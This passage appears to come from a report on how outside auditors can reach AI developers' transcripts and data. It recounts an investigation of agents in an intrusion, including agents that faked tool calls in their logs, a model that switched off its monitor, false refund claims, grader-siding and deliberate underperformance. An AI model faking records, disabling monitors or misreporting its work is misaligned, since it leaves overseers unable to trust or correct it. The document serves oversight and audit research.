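The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to a very different kind of access. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and the terms of their access. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it.

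The researchers could, however, read about 1,300 real transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much larger one.

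They then tested the new set for gaps by drawing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. The check worked because they had two real records of the same events, made in different ways. It would not work if a developer released synthetic copies of both, because an artificial message has no real author to trace.

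About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had faked, so the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments with faking, but could not rule out more sophisticated ones. A perfect synthetic copy of these transcripts would reproduce the false entries.

The other difficulty was the volume of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR says it could not rule out deliberate deception.

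OpenAI used its right to redact the report. The researchers' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased others. They marked each paraphrase and many of the cuts, and stated at the top that no unmarked redaction was important to their conclusions. This is a working example of a list of removals, which was possible because people outside the company had seen the full text.

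METR took no payment for the investigation and called it an excellent precedent. It also admitted that, while drafting the report, it had considered that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. A commenter on the report's LessWrong forum page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

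### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators stay for months and have the best chance of finding an unlabelled failure, because they can follow up a strange transcript with a new search, a question to the engineers or a fresh run of the model. They can also watch how staff decide what counts as a failure.

Access over a long period matters because some behaviour changes during training. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, tested saved versions of a model from one OpenAI training run. MINT Research reports that in one scenario, a late version sided with the automatic grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. A log of the finished model would not include the earlier behaviour. Apollo also wants outsiders to examine the training records, perhaps starting with grading instructions that an evaluator writes and the developer runs.

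A company can accommodate only a few embedded evaluators, and they may come to depend on its goodwill. They may also carry trade secrets to rivals, a fear that has led Anthropic and OpenAI to try to control what evaluators publish. Goyal and colleagues contrast this arrangement with a large body of outside auditors who have more independence but less access.

### Real transcripts with parts removed

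A developer could instead publish some original transcripts after removing names, secrets and dangerous details. METR did something close to this in 2025 with MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts labelled for behaviours such as cheating on a task's scoring and deliberate underperformance. The transcripts were much easier to share because the agents were working on evaluation tasks, not for customers. METR prompted some of the failures on purpose, so the dataset is better for studying what failures look like than for estimating how often they happen.

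For a very rare failure, one redacted transcript of a real run can be more useful than any number of synthetic ones. If the developer published the run in which the model switched off its monitor, with the customer's name and code blacked out but the sequence of commands intact, readers could see what the model did and in what order. They would also know that the failure happened, provided they trusted the developer not to have edited anything else.

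For unlabelled failures, how transcripts are chosen matters more than how they are redacted. A random 10,000 of the 100,000 transcripts would have a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12 false refund claims, while a selection by the developer might include none. An auditor could pick the run numbers after the developer had published a commitment to the full log. Redacting a transcript would change its hash, but the developer could hash each paragraph separately and reveal the hashes of the redacted ones.

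Developers could release transcripts of software tasks long before they could release medical conversations, because other details can identify a user even without a name.

| Way of access | Could it reveal an unlabelled failure? | Who could repeat the work? | What might leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic copy with validation | Yes, if someone thinks to ask about it | Anyone on the copy; the data holder on the original | Traces of unusual records; validated results |
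| Remote execution | Yes, if the auditor's program looks for it | Anyone the data holder allows | Whatever the approved output contains |
| Double-blind test | Yes, if the prompts trigger it in new runs | The evaluator, while the model is available | Little, unless the enclave has a flaw |
| On-site investigation | Yes, within the agreed questions and data | Another team the company admits | What investigators see and remember |
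| Embedded evaluators | Yes, with the best chance | Almost nobody outside | Know-how that evaluators carry to rivals |
| Redacted real transcripts | Yes, if the sample includes it | Anyone | Details that the redaction missed |

### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers and auditors may be able to bargain over these forms of access. Goyal and colleagues measured how well additional data or computing power can make up for less access to a model. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the target model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many of the target model's responses it had, and how large the auditor's network was.

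In a fairness audit, access to the model's internals hardly mattered. The auditor had to estimate the difference between a simple classifier's average predictions for two groups. With a large enough network, more responses reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs.

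In the second task, the developer cheated by sometimes answering a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions could do no better than guess, no matter how many responses they had. Detection improved when the auditor could see the model's raw score, and improved further when they could see its internal layers, because a false answer is harder to disguise at every layer. A falsified failure column in a synthetic copy is easier to disguise, because the copy includes no internal activity to check it against.

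The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply:

| What the auditor had | Score |
|---|---|
| Reply text, 3,000 labelled transcripts | 90% |
| One internal layer, 100 labelled transcripts | 92% |
| One internal layer, 3,000 labelled transcripts | 98% |

More transcripts therefore made up for most, but not all, of the missing access. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, so a developer could offer that layer and keep the rest private.

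The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 99% to 67%, and for one kind of lie it was close to guessing. Extra transcripts often made this slightly worse, apparently because the detector learned the details of the familiar lies too well. An auditor who trained a detector on known failures could easily miss the 12 refund runs if the model's false claims there were of a new kind.

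Lies also made up a large share of these tests. In the example log of 70,000 user requests, a detector that caught 90% of false claims and wrongly flagged 1% of honest conversations would find about 11 of the 12 refund runs and raise about 700 false alarms.
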